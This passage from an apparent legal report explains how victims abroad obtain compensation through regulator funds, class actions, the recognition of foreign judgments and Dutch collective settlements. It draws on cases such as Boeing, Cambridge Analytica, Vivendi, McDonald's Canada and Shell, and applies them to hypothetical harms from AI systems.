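A prosecutor can also secure compensation for families abroad by making it a condition of a settlement. One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, an automated flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had deceived the American aviation regulator about how the system worked.

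In January 2021, Boeing agreed with the Justice Department to pay a little over $2.5 billion after two crashes of its 737 MAX. The penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion, and $500 million went into a fund for the families of the people killed. Most of the families were foreign. Nearly everyone on the first flight was Indonesian, and the passengers on the second came from more than 30 countries, with Kenyans the largest group.

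The fund set aside the same amount for each person killed, about $1.45 million. Lawsuits would usually have led to different amounts for different victims, because damages often depend on what the person earned and where the family sues. Equal payments also spared families from proving in an American court what a farmer or a student would have earned. The airlines' passenger and crew lists identified everyone whose family the fund had to find.

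The families had no part in negotiating Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department, and many thought it too lenient. In October 2022 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the people killed were crime victims under American law, which meant that prosecutors should have consulted their families. Foreign relatives could rely on the ruling as well as American ones, but it came too late to change the agreement. In 2025 the department decided to end the prosecution under a new agreement that included another $444.5 million for the families. Many objected that it would spare Boeing a trial, but the judge dismissed the charge that November.

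MCAS was a simple automated system compared with modern AI, but a fund like this would suit an AI failure that killed or injured a known group of people, such as patients of particular hospitals. It would be much harder to use for people who did not know an AI system had affected them.

### Cambridge Analytica: the same data, different payments

The Cambridge Analytica affair makes it possible to compare what people in several countries received for the same conduct. A personality quiz on Facebook collected information about the people who installed it and their friends, and its developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, about 80 million users were affected.

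The largest payment was the $5 billion penalty that Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to in 2019 to settle the FTC's claim that it had broken an earlier privacy order. That would have been about $62 for each of the 80 million users, but the money went to the US Treasury. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed, and British users got none of that either.

Meta paid American users through a $725 million class action settlement. According to Fortune (2023), anyone in the United States who had a Facebook account between 24 May 2007 and 22 December 2022 could apply, without showing that the quiz had collected their data. AARP's *Second Batch of Facebook User Privacy Settlement Payments Have Begun* explains that claimants earned one point for each month with an active account and that first payments ranged from $4.89 to $38.36. The average was $29.43, according to CBS News'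 *Second Facebook privacy settlement payment is coming soon. Here's what to know* (2026), and a second round, funded by uncashed payments, began on 9 June 2026. About 28 million people applied. Paying all of them that average would have taken more than the whole settlement, so many claims must have failed.

Australians got a compensation fund because their regulator gave up seeking a penalty. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) sued Meta in March 2020. After mediation, it withdrew the case in December 2024 in return for Meta's legally enforceable promise to pay A$50 million to affected users. Meta did not admit liability.

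Only 53 people in Australia had installed the quiz, but it could have requested data about their 311,074 Facebook friends there. The undertaking published by the OAIC covers people in both groups, regardless of citizenship, who had a Facebook account between 2 November 2013 and 17 December 2015 and spent at least 30 days in Australia in that period. People who had suffered a specific loss could apply for a larger payment with evidence, while those with only general concern or embarrassment could make a declaration and receive a standard amount. Meta said it knew of no evidence that Australians' data had reached Cambridge Analytica, so the programme in effect pays people for the risk that it did and the worry this caused.

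Suppose five people were all Facebook friends of someone who installed the quiz in Sydney:

- An Australian who lived in Sydney could apply to the Australian programme.
- A Brazilian student who spent one semester there in 2014 could apply on the same terms.
- An Australian who lived in London throughout the period, and never spent 30 days at home, could not apply.
- An American in Chicago could not apply to the Australian programme but could claim in the United States.
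- A British user who had never lived in either country had no fund to apply to.

A person who had lived in both Australia and the United States might have met both sets of rules, but the Australian administrator could refuse anyone who had registered for payment in a foreign case over the affair, regardless of how much they received. Someone who had claimed $10 in the United States could lose a larger Australian payment.

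Registration closed on 31 December 2025. More than 300,000 people were eligible, according to OAIC figures, and Information Age calculated that each would get around A$160 if all of them applied and received equal amounts. The accounting firm KPMG, which runs the programme at Meta's expense, planned to finish its assessments in June 2026 and pay people in early August. Meta has until 17 December 2026 to tell the regulator how much the claimants are getting in total, according to an OAIC briefing.

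The total matters because any money left over goes to the Australian government. Daily Excelsior's *Were you on Facebook 10 years ago?* notes that KPMG could cap individual payments, and quotes Meta as saying that any cap would be set only after registration closed. If the cap is low and few people apply, much of the fund could go to the government, as a penalty would have. The American settlement instead sent uncashed money to other claimants.

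The programme also affected another route to compensation, a complaint to Australia's regulator, the OAIC. The OAIC can award damages when it upholds a complaint, and in 2023 it awarded A$5,000 to a man whose prescription records a government department had misused. Lawyers had brought a representative complaint against Meta for a group of users, but the OAIC decided not to investigate it further, partly because it considered Meta was already dealing with the matter adequately through the undertaking. An affected user who missed the registration deadline may therefore be unable to rely on that complaint either.

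### Foreign bribery and the UK's compensation principles

In the American and Australian cases, the authorities were compensating individuals, but when a company bribes foreign officials, the victim is often a whole country. StAR's *Left out of the Bargain*, the source of the 3 percent figure at the start of this report, found that most of the affected countries had taken no part in the settlements. Prosecutors and companies negotiated, often in private, and the government whose officials had allegedly taken the bribes might hear about the deal only when it became public, too late to submit evidence of its losses or ask for a share.

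StAR recommended that prosecutors inform affected countries earlier and help them take part. The United Nations Convention against Corruption already requires its members to let their courts order compensation for other member states. It does not set how much of a settlement those states should receive, and many settlements involve no court decision on the victims' losses.

In 2018, Britain's Serious Fraud Office, Crown Prosecution Service and National Crime Agency published principles that commit them to considering compensation for overseas victims in every relevant case of bribery, corruption or economic crime, and to using whatever legal means they have to obtain it. They also promise to work with other parts of government to identify victims, gather evidence of their losses and find a safe way to pay. Payment needs particular care when the officials who took the bribes may still be in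 office.

In an earlier British case, the arms company BAE Systems agreed in 2010 to pay up to £30 million for the benefit of the people of Tanzania, after an investigation into its sale of a radar system to the Tanzanian government. Most of the money went to school textbooks and desks. This kept it away from the officials involved in the sale, but it also meant that nobody was compensated for an individual loss.

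The principles commit prosecutors to try to compensate victims abroad, but they don't change the law on compensation. British criminal courts tend to order it only when the loss is easy to establish, and Nigeria failed to get it in the Glencore case four years after the principles appeared. The principles could still help some victims of AI-related crime. If British prosecutors convicted the operators of a fake AI trading platform, they would have to consider compensation for customers in Ghana as well as those in Leeds. The principles do not cover the ICO or Ofcom, which deal with most complaints about privacy and harmful content.

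### What the FTC's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could bring

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has not accused either company of breaking the law, and such an investigation can end without a case.

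If the FTC brings a case, it could cover people abroad. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so decisions about what to tell customers probably count as material conduct in the United States under the SAFE WEB Act. Paying subscribers would also be fairly easy to find, because the companies have their email addresses and payment records, much as Western Union had its transfer numbers. The companies could refund a subscriber in Brazil through the card she used to pay.

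However, the law would make a large fund difficult to obtain. The FTC generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an existing order, and any penalty would go to the Treasury. To obtain refunds, the FTC would need to show a rule violation, win an administrative case about dishonest conduct, or get the company to agree. If it claimed that a company had exaggerated its chatbot's safety, it would probably have to use one of the last two options.

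Refunds would also go mainly to people who had paid for something. If the FTC showed that a company had misled subscribers about its safeguards and won back three months of a $20 monthly subscription, each subscriber would receive $60. Free users would probably get no refund, nor would people whose private records an AI agent had exposed while working for somebody else.

An FTC order could help victims abroad more than a refund. The FTC has made companies delete data they obtained unlawfully, along with the algorithms they built from it, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. Deleting a model removes it for people in every country. A company might also apply a new safeguard worldwide, although an FTC order would not necessarily require this.

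The documents may help people abroad even more. Under the SAFE WEB Act, the FTC can share confidential evidence with foreign law enforcement agencies, and by 2023 it had done so 175 times, with 43 agencies in 20 countries. It can also gather evidence at their request. In 2014 it obtained a court order requiring an American company to provide documents and testimony that Canada's Competition Bureau needed for a case about misleading charges by mobile phone companies. The Bureau later secured more than $24 million in refunds, according to the FTC. A foreign regulator investigating OpenAI or Anthropic could ask for similar help, but an injured person could not request the confidential files from the FTC for a private lawsuit.

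These powers to share evidence expire on the same day in September 2027 as the authority to seek restitution for foreign victims. FTC investigations often take longer than the time left.

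## Foreign class actions: who is included and whom the result binds

A private class action in the company's own country can include victims abroad, so they do not have to wait for a regulator such as the FTC.

In American federal courts, the lawyers bringing a class action propose a definition of the class, such as everyone who bought a product between two dates. The judge accepts the class only if it meets the tests in Rule 23 of the federal court rules. The class must be too large for its members to sue together in the ordinary way, and its members must share questions of law or fact. The people suing on its behalf must have claims typical of the class and no conflict of interest with the other members. In most cases about money, the common questions must also outweigh the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. In these cases, everyone who fits the definition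 is included unless they opt out.

### Why American class actions usually leave out people abroad

Rule 23 does not mention nationality or residence, but the law behind a claim may not cover people abroad. Investors who had bought National Australia Bank's shares in Australia accused the bank of hiding problems at a mortgage company it owned in Florida. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the main American law against securities fraud covers only shares listed on an American exchange or bought in the United States. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the federal appeals court in New York had previously looked at how much of the fraudulent conduct took place in the United States.

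*Morrison* matters beyond the stock market because it relied on a general presumption that federal statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so. American copyright law covers copying done in the United States, wherever the author lives, so the Anthropic settlement could include a Kenyan novelist. State laws also have limits. Illinois's biometric privacy statute generally applies only if the important events took place mainly in Illinois, so a woman in Warsaw would find it hard to use against Clearview. A subscriber in Brazil may be able to rely on California's consumer laws if the company misled her from its California offices.

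Even if American law applies, a judge can dismiss a case under the doctrine of forum non conveniens because a court in another country is better placed to hear it. The judge checks that the other court can offer a remedy, then considers where the witnesses and documents are and which country has more interest in the dispute. The judge gives less weight to a foreigner's decision to sue in the United States than to a resident's. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' claims to India, on condition that the company accept the authority of the Indian courts. The Indian government settled the claims in 1989 for $470 million. In an AI case, the engineers and their records might be in California and the injured people and their doctors in India.

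Differences between national laws are another obstacle. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in thirty countries, the judge may have to apply thirty sets of negligence rules, and the individual questions could then outweigh the common ones. Dividing the class by country would help, but after the Clearview ruling on separate representation, groups with weaker claims may each need their own lawyer.

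Finally, a judge may doubt that foreign courts will respect the result. If the company wins, American class members can't sue again, but a member in Vienna might be able to if Austrian courts ignore the American judgment. In a 1975 case about a Canadian company based in Switzerland, only 386 of some 50,000 investors were American. The federal appeals court in New York thought that a company that beat a class was entitled to "a victory no less broad than a defeat would have been", but unchallenged evidence showed that five European countries would let the foreign investors sue again after losing. Partly for that reason, the court excluded them.

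### Vivendi: a different answer for each country

In *In re Vivendi Universal, S.A. Securities Litigation* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York made this test more precise. Vivendi, a French media group, had borrowed heavily to buy American companies such as Universal Studios. Investors accused it of hiding a cash crisis that brought down its share price in 2002. French investors owned about 37 percent of the shares and Americans about 25 percent. Because Vivendi's two top executives had moved to the United States in 2001, the law before *Morrison* allowed the court to apply American law even to shares bought in Paris.

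Judge Richard Holwell decided which foreign investors to include by asking whether each country's courts would probably accept an American class judgment as final. Hardly any foreign court had faced the question, so he relied mainly on statements from experts hired by the two sides.

| Country | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France | French law did not allow opt-out class actions, but trade unions could already sue for employees without each one's consent | Included |
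| England | One person could sue for others with the same interest, and the result could bind them all | Included |
| Netherlands | The investors' expert predicted recognition, and Vivendi offered no evidence against it | Included |
| Germany | No German procedure bound people who had not taken part, and the investors' own expert said only that recognition could not be ruled out | Excluded |
| Austria | Austrian law required a treaty or decree on mutual recognition, and there was none with the United States | Excluded |

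The hardest question was whether an opt-out judgment would offend French public policy. Vivendi's experts said that in France nobody can sue through someone else without being named, and that nobody should become a claimant without agreeing. A class member who never saw the notice could lose her claim without a chance to speak. Judge Holwell thought these objections fell short of the French standard, under which courts reject a foreign rule only if it violates principles of universal justice. But he accepted that a French court might bind only members who had received notice.

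Vivendi tried again to exclude French investors from the class, submitting letters from French justice ministry officials who considered opt-out class actions unconstitutional. In *In re Vivendi Universal, S.A. Securities Litigation* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York kept the investors in the class because the judge had already weighed the same arguments. A French court later allowed them to take part without deciding whether France would enforce the outcome, according to The D&O Diary's *French Vivendi Investors O.K. to Participate in U.S. Class, French Court Holds* (2010).

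These predictions depended on the evidence as well as the law. Dutch investors were included in the class partly because nobody argued against including them. The predictions are also dated, because France and Germany now have collective actions. But both countries require people to opt in, so a company could still argue that their courts would reject the result of an opt-out action.

In January 2010 a jury found Vivendi liable, and lawyers estimated the damages at more than $9 billion. The Supreme Court decided *Morrison* five months later. Cleary Gottlieb's *Trial Court Significantly Reduces High-Profile Vivendi Jury Award* describes how Judge Holwell then dismissed the claims of everyone who had bought ordinary shares overseas. He kept only the claims of people who had bought American depositary receipts, certificates that represent foreign shares and trade in New York. French investors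 who had bought their shares in Paris therefore lost their American claims about a year after the verdict.

The list of countries still applied to those who remained. According to The D&O Diary, a French buyer of the certificates was in the class, but a German buyer was not. Excluded investors could sue separately, but most of those who did had their claims dismissed under *Morrison* in 2012, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Gamco Investors v. Vivendi Universal*. Others sued in France. The legal blog Conflict of Laws reports that their lawyer cited *Morrison* as the reason.

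Canadian courts have been more willing to include people abroad in class actions. The law firm Fasken found that Canadian courts, especially in Ontario, had certified such classes with little concern about how other countries would treat the judgment. This makes it easier to join a class, but leaves a later court to decide whom the result binds.

### When a foreign release binds people at home

That later court is usually in the victim's own country, and the company is usually the one asking for recognition, as in the example of Ana and the budgeting app. A claimant in an ordinary lawsuit can hardly object to the authority of a court they chose, but Ana did not choose the court in country A.

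In *Currie v. McDonald's Restaurants of Canada Ltd* (2005), the Court of Appeal for Ontario set out how Canadian courts decide whether a foreign class action binds Canadians. McDonald's ran prize games in its North American restaurants. In August 2001 American prosecutors charged Jerome Jacobson, who worked for its marketing contractor, with embezzling prizes, and customers filed a class action in Illinois the next day. The settlement covered Canadians, who had until 28 August 2002 to opt out. Nine days before that deadline, Jacobson testified that McDonald's had told the contractor to keep the most valuable prizes out of Canada. The Illinois claimants never made this allegation, but the settlement's release of claims was broad enough to cover it.

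Greg Currie then sued in Ontario on behalf of Canadian customers, and McDonald's asked the court to stop him because of the Illinois settlement. The court refused because Canadians had received poor notice. For most English-speaking Canadians, the notice consisted of advertisements in two issues of *Maclean's* magazine. Currie's expert called the text "wall to wall legalese", which the first judge considered an understatement. The expert also estimated that the notice reached about 30 percent of Canadian adults who ate at burger restaurants, compared with 72 percent of fast-food customers for the American notice. McDonald's expert thought this estimate left out many readers.

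McDonald's pointed out that Ontario courts had accepted weaker notice in local cases where each person had very little at stake. The appeal judges held that an international case was different, because the Illinois court's power over Canadians depended partly on their failure to opt out. People can't choose to stay in a case they don't know about. The judges also saw no reason to give Canadians worse notice than Americans with much the same claims.

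McDonald's might have won if the notice had been better. The court said that failing to opt out can count as accepting a foreign court's authority if the dispute has a real and substantial connection to that country and the people abroad had adequate representation and fair procedures. It refused to require people abroad to opt in, because hardly anyone would do so for a tiny claim. *USA-Canada Class Actions*, an article on the case, therefore describes the decision as encouraging for cross-border settlements, even though McDonald's lost.

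The connection matters more when the victim has had no dealings abroad. The judges contrasted McDonald's customers, who had bought burgers in Ontario, with an Ontarian who orders goods by post from a foreign seller and could reasonably expect a foreign court to settle a dispute about the purchase. By that reasoning, a Canadian who pays a San Francisco company directly for a chatbot would be easier to bind than one whose photo Clearview copied without her knowledge.

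Adequate representation protects class members abroad from an unfair settlement. A company might offer American class members $20 each and Canadians with the same claim $2, and the class's lawyers might agree because none of their named clients lives in Canada. The Ontario judges mentioned this risk but did not need to decide whether it had happened.

Preston Parsons, another Canadian customer, had gone to the Illinois court to object to the settlement. The first Ontario judge held that he had accepted that court's authority by doing so, and dismissed the separate class action he had started in Ontario. Parsons therefore lost his claim, although Canadians who did nothing kept theirs. A victim who wants to sue at home should opt out of a foreign settlement, or at least get local advice before objecting to it.

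The court expected that if Currie won, the trial judge would take into account anything Canadians had already received from the Illinois settlement, so keeping a claim does not mean being paid twice.

### Canada Post: a settlement with somebody else's lawyer

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Post Corp. v. Lépine* (2009) concerned two Canadian provinces, but the court applied the Quebec rules that also govern judgments from other countries. In 2000 Canada Post began selling a $9.95 CD-ROM that promised free internet access for life. It sold nearly 147,000 and ended the service a year later. In February 2002 Michel Lépine asked a Quebec court for permission to bring a class action for buyers in the province. Seven weeks later Paul McArthur started a case in Ontario that excluded Quebec residents.

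Canada Post offered a refund and three months of free internet access. McArthur accepted, but Lépine refused. The parties to the Ontario settlement then extended it to Quebec residents. Canada Post was trying to obtain from McArthur a release that also covered these residents, although their own representative, Lépine, had refused the offer. The Ontario court approved the settlement on 22 December 2003, and the Quebec court authorised Lépine's case the next day.

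Two notices then appeared in Quebec. The first, in February 2004, described Lépine's case and gave people until 21 April to leave it. The second, on 7 April, announced a settlement of cases in Ontario and British Columbia, without mentioning Lépine's case or explaining that the settlement applied to Quebec. Readers in Quebec could easily have concluded that it didn't concern them, and the Supreme Court refused to recognise the Ontario judgment for this reason. The court required a procedure likely to reach class members and wording they could understand in their situation, but not proof that every member had seen a notice.

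The court's second reason was that Quebec law does not recognise an outside judgment if a case between the same parties, on the same facts and with the same aim, was already before a Quebec court. Canada Post argued that Lépine's case began only when the judge authorised it, a day after the Ontario approval, but the Supreme Court counted from his original application. So filing early in Quebec can protect a group from a later settlement elsewhere. But a Quebec court can't refuse recognition just because the other court should have left the case to Quebec. It asks only whether the other court had jurisdiction, and Canada Post's head office in Ontario was enough to establish that.

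Later Canadian cases applied the same approach to notice. In 2020 the Court of Appeal for Ontario held that a release bound a business that had never received notice, because the steps taken to inform the class were adequate, as Eizenga explains in *Other Notable Cases and Developments in 2020* (2021). So Ana would need to show more than that she had missed the notice. Lerners' *Effective Interjurisdictional Notice* describes a Manitoba case about two payday lenders, Cash Store and Instaloans. The judge found the notice inadequate for Instaloans customers because its heading left out Instaloans, which could have led them to think the notice did not concern them. The judge found this even though more Instaloans customers than Cash Store customers had claimed money.

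An AI company can often email its subscribers about a settlement in their own languages, but it may be able to reach people who never used the product only through advertisements. A release is therefore more likely to bind paying customers than people who appear in deepfakes or scraped photographs.

### Judgments between EU countries

A victim who has won her case and wants to collect in another country can get the judgment recognized most easily within the European Union. Under a 2012 regulation, Brussels I Recast, a court in one member state must generally accept a civil judgment from another without a separate recognition procedure. Suppose a Spanish court awards a woman €20,000 for a sexual deepfake. She gets a standard certificate from that court and takes it, with the judgment, to the enforcement authorities in Ireland. The Irish courts can't reconsider whether the Spanish court was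 right and usually can't question its jurisdiction.

The regulation covers claims about privacy, data protection and defamation, so it helps with profiling, in which software uses personal data to predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan. It also covers judgments against companies from outside the EU, but the company named in the judgment must have assets in the EU to seize. The regulation can't help a victim collect from Clearview, which has none. A judgment against xAI would not automatically let a victim seize money belonging to X's Irish company.

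Courts can refuse recognition in a few situations, such as when the company did not receive the claim in time to defend itself or the judgment clearly violates public policy. The football club Real Madrid and one of its doctors won €330,000 in Spain from the newspaper *Le Monde* for an article linking the club to doping. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that French courts must refuse to enforce such an award to the extent that it would clearly violate press freedom. An AI company might make a similar argument against a very large award over something its chatbot said, but the argument would be weaker for a sexual deepfake of a private person.

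Orders to stop, including many interim ones, can also be enforced across borders under the regulation. Offlimits could try to enforce the Dutch order about Grok against X's Irish company in Ireland. To collect the daily penalties there, it would first need a Dutch court to set the total.

The regulation provides less guidance on people who never took part in a group case. The rule on late notice protects defendants, so a group member would probably have to argue that binding her without a hearing violated public policy. This matters most for Dutch settlements, which can cover people all over Europe.

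### The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention

Outside the EU, recognition depends mostly on national law and a few treaties. The broadest recent attempt at common rules is the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), drafted by the HCCH, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague. It has been in force since September 2023 and applies between the EU and the UK, which joined in July 2025. The United States signed it in 2022 but had not ratified it by late 2025. According to JD Supra, the convention covers a judgment only if the lawsuit began after the convention took effect between the two countries.

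The convention excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, so it is not much use to many victims of AI systems. If the MP Jess Asato won damages in London over Grok and had to collect them in Ireland, she probably could not rely on it. She could still ask an Irish court to enforce the judgment under ordinary Irish law, which usually requires that the company was present in England or took part in the case there.

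It is less certain whether the convention covers profiling claims, because it excludes privacy without defining it. Courts will have to decide whether the exclusion covers every misuse of personal data. A man wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm might avoid the problem by suing for discrimination or breach of contract instead. The convention covers ordinary contract claims, such as one for overcharging by an app.

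The judgment must also have one of the convention's listed links to the country where it was made. For a claim outside contract, one such link is that the act that caused a death, a physical injury or damage to property took place there. This link does not cover distress or purely financial loss. A German patient injured by a chatbot's advice might win in Germany, but the company could argue that the act took place in California, where it designed the chatbot. She would then need another link, for instance that the company had defended the case in Germany without disputing the court's jurisdiction.

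Courts may refuse to enforce damages that do not compensate for actual loss. If a court awarded $10,000 for distress and $90,000 to punish the company, a court in another country might enforce only the $10,000. Fixed sums awarded without proof of loss, such as those under Illinois's biometric privacy statute, could be disputed for the same reason.

The convention gives companies only limited help with releases. It provides for the enforcement of court-approved settlements but does not mention their recognition, which a company would need to stop Ana suing. The company could argue that the order approving the settlement was itself a judgment, but it would still need a link between Ana and the court in country A. One of the links the convention lists is that the person brought the claim, which fits someone who opted in much better than someone who failed to opt out.

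### Collecting damages where fines cannot follow

Courts that refuse to collect foreign fines can still enforce foreign compensation awards, because those are debts between private parties. The Hague Convention makes the same distinction by covering private law and leaving out public law, as Beaumont explains in *Judgments Convention* (2020). An award that a regulator obtained for consumers might still qualify under the Convention or the American model law.

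If a Frenchwoman won €5,000 from Clearview in a French court for the misuse of her face, she might be able to collect it under the same New York statute that excludes the French regulator's fine. She would have to show that the judgment was final and enforceable in France. Clearview could object that the French court had no jurisdiction over it, that the procedure was unfair, or that the result violated New York's public policy. The jurisdictional objection would be hard to make if Clearview had defended the French case on the merits. If it had ignored the case, as it has ignored European regulators, the New York judge would probably have to examine Clearview's links to France.

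A New York lawyer could easily cost more than €5,000. A judgment for 10,000 people with the same €5,000 claim would be worth €50 million, which would justify the expense, although Clearview might not have the money to pay it.

The SPEECH Act, a federal law of 2010, also bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the claimant would also have won under American law. If the Australian mayor had sued OpenAI in Australia over ChatGPT's false account of him and won, he might not have been able to collect in California. He would not have needed an American court if the company had enough money in Australia.

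### The companies' case for worldwide finality

Companies that settle with people in many countries want every release to be enforceable. In *In re Vivendi Universal, S.A. Securities Litigation* (2007), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, summarises its request that an appeals court review the Vivendi class. The Chamber wanted "a virtual certainty" that a judgment would be final in a foreign investor's own country before that investor could join. Otherwise, foreign members could share in a victory but, unlike Americans, sue again after a defeat.

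Finality can help victims too. If the budgeting app company thought the courts in country B would ignore the release, it might settle only with the 600,000 people in country A, for $12 million instead of $20 million, and Ana's neighbours would get nothing. In *Currie*, the Court of Appeal for Ontario expected recognition to encourage companies to extend settlements to people abroad, who would then receive something without having to sue.

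But the same court, citing the legal scholar Henry Monaghan, warned that companies may use class actions to end claims cheaply. The risk of a second lawsuit gives companies a reason to offer people abroad a fair settlement and notify them of it properly.

Judge Holwell thought second lawsuits were unlikely. An investor who sued again in Europe would usually have to pay her own lawyer as the case went along, and the company's costs too if she lost. When he ruled, Vivendi faced only two individual shareholder suits in France. Excluded investors did sue there later, but no court had finally decided their claims, and some were American funds with far more at stake than a subscriber with a $40 claim.

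He also suggested a form that would bind anyone who claimed money from a settlement. If the release covered people abroad only once they had accepted payment, Ana's neighbours would give up their claims by taking their $20, while Ana, who never applied, would keep hers. The company would face little risk from Ana alone, but much more if someone like Greg Currie sued in country B on behalf of everyone who had not been paid.

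## The Dutch procedure for making a worldwide settlement binding

A company that wants one release to hold in many countries can try to settle in the Netherlands. Under the Dutch collective settlement act (WCAM), in force since July 2005, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal can make a settlement binding on everyone it covers, including people abroad, unless they opt out. Nobody has to sue the company first. But the court can act only on an agreement, so it can't use the WCAM to make an unwilling company pay.

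The law's drafters were thinking mainly of people harmed by DES, a hormone drug once prescribed in pregnancy. Van Lith's 2010 study for the Dutch justice ministry, *The Dutch Collective Settlements Act and Private International Law*, notes that the government advised in its explanatory memorandum limiting settlements to people in the Netherlands, because it did not expect Dutch foundations to represent foreigners well enough. Within four years, the court had approved a settlement for investors worldwide.

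### From agreement to payment

The rules are in the Dutch Civil Code (CC) and Code of Civil Procedure (CCP).

| Step | What happens | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The company and a foundation or association that represents the victims agree on the events covered, the groups of victims and the payment for each group | CC 7:907(1) and (2) |
| Joint petition | Both sides ask the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to make the agreement binding. This interrupts the time limit for suing the company, which can have pending lawsuits suspended | CCP 1013 and 1015; CC 7:907(5) |
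| First notice | Victims learn of the petition and the hearing | CCP 1013(5) |
| Objections | Victims can oppose the agreement in writing or at the hearing | CCP 1013 |
| Test | The court checks the payments, the protection of victims' interests and whether the organisations are representative | CC 7:907(3) |
| Binding declaration | The court makes the agreement binding, and victims receive a second notice | CCP 1017(3) |
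| Opt-out | Victims have at least three months to withdraw | CC 7:908(2) |
| Claims and payment | Victims apply, and an administrator checks their claims and pays them | Terms of the agreement |

Suppose the company behind the budgeting app agrees with a Dutch foundation to pay each of the app's million subscribers $20. Ana, in country B, should hear about the petition in time to tell the court that $20 is too little for a $40 overcharge. If the court approves the deal anyway, she can still opt out and keep her claim. According to JD Supra (2017), this sequence differs from the American one because Ana doesn't have to decide whether to opt out until the court has heard the objections and approved the terms.

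The court must refuse to make the settlement binding if the payments are unreasonable given the size of the loss, its possible causes, and how quickly and easily people can get the money. Under article 7:907(4), it can let the parties revise an inadequate agreement. The agreement may allow the company to cancel if too many people opt out. Even people who wanted the $20 would then not get it.

Under Article 7:908(3), people who could not have known of their loss when the notice appeared can get a separate period of at least six months to opt out. A job applicant who learns years later that a faulty AI system rejected him might qualify, but someone who knew of her loss and missed the notice would not.

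### Shell: a penalty, a class action and a Dutch settlement

In January 2004 the oil company Shell announced that it had overstated its proven oil and gas reserves, and its share price fell. The overstatement for 2002 was 4.47 billion barrels, or about 23 percent, according to the SEC's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and the "Shell" Transport and Trading Company, P.L.C* (2004). Investors sued in New Jersey within weeks, and their proposed class included Europeans who had bought the shares outside the United States.

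That August, Shell settled with the SEC for a $120 million penalty, without admitting or denying the agency's findings, and with the British financial regulator for £17 million. A federal court in Texas put the American penalty into a Fair Fund for investors rather than sending it to the Treasury. The fund's terms appear in the *Notice of Distribution of SEC Settlement Fund to Royal Dutch Shell Investors* (2008). Anyone who had bought the shares directly between April 1999 and March 2004 could apply, including people who bought them in Amsterdam or London. The plan required a website in six languages.

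In April 2010 the fund began paying about $113.5 million to more than 84,000 investors in the United States and 56 other countries, according to NYU Law's *SEC Announces $113.5 Million Distribution in Royal Dutch Shell Fair Fund* (2010). The payments averaged roughly $1,350 per investor and began more than five years after Shell paid the penalty. Investors who took the money did not have to release any claim against Shell.

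In a separate and larger Dutch settlement, Shell agreed in April 2007 to pay $352.6 million to investors who both lived and bought their shares outside the United States. One of the organisations it negotiated with was a foundation that Shell financed, which raises doubt about how hard the foundation would bargain. But the Dutch investors' association VEB and two large Dutch pension funds also signed. The D&O Diary (2009) reports that the foundation represented more than 150 institutional investors from 17 European countries, Canada and Australia.

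The New Jersey case was still undecided, so the parties added two clauses to the Dutch agreement. If the American court accepted the foreign investors, the agreement would lapse and those investors could join the class action. If American investors settled on better terms, Shell would improve the Dutch agreement to match. In November 2007 the New Jersey court refused jurisdiction over the foreign investors because too little of Shell's conduct had taken place in the United States. The American investors then reached their own settlement, and Shell raised the Dutch amount to match. On 29 May 2009 the Amsterdam court declared the Dutch agreement binding.

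Published totals differ because of this increase. The original total was $352.6 million, and The D&O Diary gives the final total as $381 million. Neither includes the SEC's $120 million. Advocatie (2009), a Dutch legal news site, reported a little over €352 million, but the settlement was in dollars.

A teacher in Leiden who bought Royal Dutch shares in Amsterdam in 2002 could therefore apply to both funds, and only the Dutch one required her to give up her claim against Shell.

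The American lawsuit was probably the main reason Shell paid people like her. When Shell signed the Dutch deal, the New Jersey court could still have included foreign investors in the lawsuit, and in The D&O Diary's view, the deal depended on that lawsuit. Since *Morrison*, investors who buy shares on foreign exchanges can no longer use an American lawsuit to press a company to settle, but victims of an AI company may be able to if American law covers what the company did.

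### Converium: a Swiss dispute settled in Amsterdam

Shell was partly Dutch and had many Dutch investors, but Converium, a Swiss company that insured other insurers, had hardly any connection to the Netherlands. Zurich Financial Services, also Swiss, had sold it on the stock market in 2001. Between 2002 and 2004 Converium repeatedly announced that it had to set aside more money for future claims, and its shares fell.

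Investors sued both companies in New York. The court accepted Americans and anyone who had bought on an American exchange, but excluded foreigners who had bought elsewhere. The investors it accepted reached settlements. In July 2010 the companies also agreed to pay the excluded investors $58.4 million, with $40 million from Converium and $18.4 million from Zurich, according to Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Converium Holding AG International Settlements*. About 12,000 investors had been excluded, mostly in Switzerland and the UK, and only about 200 of them were Dutch.

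Bosters (2010), in *Jurisdiction of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in the Converium Settlement Case*, explains why the court thought it could hear the case. European rules let a court that has jurisdiction over one defendant also hear closely connected claims against others. The court treated the investors as defendants, as if the companies were suing them, and extended its jurisdiction over the 200 Dutch investors to those in the rest of Europe. It also relied on a rule that gives jurisdiction over contract disputes to the courts of the place where the contract must be performed, since a Dutch foundation was going to pay the investors from the Netherlands. For investors outside Europe, the court applied Dutch law and found that the foundation, the investors' association and the place of payment connected the case sufficiently to the Netherlands.

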